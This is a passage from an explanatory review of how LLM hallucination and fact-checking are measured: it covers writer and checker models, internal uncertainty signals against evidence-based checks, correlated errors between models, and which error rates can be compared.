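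Their other test supports this. They altered records of AI agents using tools so that a step conflicted with the user's request or a tool's output, which a checker could detect from the record alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% and Llama-3.3-70B 64% on the English passages, but 72% and 71% on the English agent records. Knowing more facts gave Gemini almost no advantage on those records. On the Chinese records, most of the models did no better than guessing, so supplying the reference doesn't make checking easy.

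Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that a Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but checking a remembered fact takes nearly the same knowledge as stating it. That fits the six commercial models ranking in the same order as writers and as checkers, although the experiments with invented facts show that a model can recognize some facts it can't recall.

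A low hallucination rate on summaries is a poor predictor of how well a model writes or checks claims from memory. GPT-5.4 nano had a rate of 3.1% on Vectara's leaderboard, yet it came last as both writer and checker when Davidson and colleagues tested models that way. Accurate summarizing requires staying close to a text, so a low rate might predict how well a model checks claims against supplied evidence, but none of these studies tested that directly.

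### Internal signals and outside evidence

A checker can also use signs of the writer's uncertainty, as semantic entropy does. In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared such methods with evidence-based ones on the same answers. Researchers had rarely done this because datasets like FEVER contain finished claims but no record of how a model produced them.

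Su and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answer 500 questions from each of six question sets, and recorded the models' internal signals as they generated the answers. A larger Qwen model labelled the answers using the answer key and reference evidence. Four students checked 1,602 of these labels and agreed with at least 97% of each kind of label. The evidence-based checkers didn't see the reference evidence and had to search Wikipedia.

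Neither approach was better overall. The best method using internal signals scored higher than the best evidence-based method in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and lower in the other five. This small lead is doubtful because Su and colleagues tried 13 internal methods and only four evidence-based ones, which gave the internal methods more chances to produce a high score. The evidence-based methods also used keyword search, which Guan and colleagues had found weaker than neural search.

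Evidence-based checkers and internal methods fail on different answers. When one method was wrong, a method of the other kind was right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for another method of the same kind. Evidence-based checkers fail when their search fails. In one example, the checker accepted an answer that credited the theme from *S.W.A.T.* to the wrong composers after the search found nothing relevant. Internal methods raise false alarms when a correct answer can be worded in many ways, because they count uncertainty about wording as uncertainty about the fact.

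Su and colleagues combined them in two ways. One averages the two scores. The other, a pipeline, trusts the evidence-based verdict if it is "supported" or "contradicted", and uses the internal signal only if the verdict is "not enough information". Averaging their published AUROC figures over the 12 combinations gives:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Evidence, with a language model as verifier | 0.65 |
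| Internal uncertainty (entropy adjusted for length) | 0.69 |
| Average of those two scores | 0.72 |
| Pipeline | 0.76 |

No single method averaged above 0.69, so combining methods does help, though 0.76 is still modest. Su and colleagues describe the combined methods as consistently better, which slightly overstates the result, because even the best combination scored below the best single method in two of the 12 columns.

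Internal signals also miss errors that the writer makes confidently. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) examines errors that arise because two names often occur together in the training data. The stronger the association, the more confident and consistent the wrong answers were. For the strongest associations, most detectors barely beat guessing. A checker that falls back on internal uncertainty would therefore miss many of these errors.

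### A checker that shares the writer's mistakes

Suppose a writer produces 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. It accepts 40 false claims and 720 true ones, so 40 out of 760 accepted claims, or 5.3%, are false. In general, if the writer is wrong on a share $e$ of claims, and the checker catches a share $c$ of the false ones and rejects a share $r$ of the true ones, the false share of accepted claims is

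$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

Now suppose that half of the writer's errors are misconceptions that the checker shares and never catches. It still catches 80% of the others, so it catches 40% overall:

| | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 40 | 120 |
| True claims accepted | 720 | 720 |
| False share of accepted claims | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| Checker's accuracy | 88% | 80% |

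The weaker checker is only as accurate as accepting every claim, so its corrected utility, as defined by Davidson and colleagues, is zero. But it reduces the share of false claims among those accepted from 20% to 14.3%, while rejecting 80 true claims. Lu and colleagues measure this benefit as "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the writer's original accuracy. Here it is 14.7 percentage points for the stronger checker and 5.7 for the weaker one.

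A second check helps much less when the checker shares the same misconceptions. It would reduce the false share only from 14.3% to 13.8%, because 100 of the remaining false claims would pass every time. If the second checker instead made independent errors at the original rates, the false share would fall from 5.3% to 1.2%.

In practice, checkers share mistakes with writers. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine problem sets and found that checkers too readily accepted wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. Better solvers made this mistake more often. The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked a model from another family. Even across families, the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

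Besides shared misconceptions, self-checking during writing may be part of the explanation. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's original solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, so these models may already have corrected the errors they could detect, leaving fewer for a second check to find.

Using another company's model as the checker helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. The random baseline is rather low, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

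Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, used as verifiers, both accepted the same false basketball score in 17% of cases, 2.3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Using a different kind of judge may not prevent shared errors either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized decision model.

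A checker's catch rate on a public benchmark may therefore overstate how many of a particular writer's errors it catches, which is another reason to validate the checker on that writer's claims. Giving the checker outside evidence probably helps more than changing the model, because the evidence can contradict an error that both models share.

### Which rates are comparable

Even when the same model does every task, its error rates may count different things:

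| Task | Reference | Usual unit | True additions | Abstention | Harm from a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | The source document | Summary or atomic claim | Unsupported, though some evaluators accept them | Rarely appropriate, so counted separately | The reader attributes something to the document that isn't in it |
| Closed-book answering | An answer key or the world | Answer | Acceptable | Appropriate when the model doesn't know | The reader believes a falsehood and has no source to check |
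| Document-grounded answering | Supplied or retrieved passages | Answer or cited claim | Unsupported | Appropriate when the passages lack the answer | The reader trusts a source that doesn't support the answer |
| Verification | The evidence, with a reference verdict | Verdict, with rationale statements counted separately | Unsupported insertions, which may change the verdict | A verdict in its own right: not enough information | A false claim gains the authority of having passed a check |

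Hallucination rates for summarization and document-grounded answering are comparable if both tasks use the support rule, the same unit and the same treatment of refusals. If the unit is the whole output, the outputs should also be similar in length. Any remaining difference may come from harder documents or questions.

Closed-book and document-grounded hallucination rates are comparable if both are measured with the same questions and answer key, and true additions don't count as errors. The difference between the rates then estimates how much the documents improve factual correctness. It would not estimate this if the closed-book rate counted wrong answers and the document-grounded rate counted unsupported claims.

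A writer's hallucination rate and a checker's error rate aren't directly comparable. Being wrong on 10% of claims may be good for a writer, but a checker that is wrong on 10% of its verdicts may be no better than one that accepts everything. The writer-checker formula relates the two, using the writer's error rate per claim and the checker's two error rates on those same claims.

Comparing rankings is safer than comparing rates. An evaluator can run the same models on two tests and check whether they rank similarly, as Qiu and colleagues did, even though the scores have different units. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports four separate scores, for answering from memory, from documents, with search, and about images, and combines them into one. The separate scores are better than the combined one for choosing a model for a particular job, but none of them measures how well a model would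 check another model's claims.
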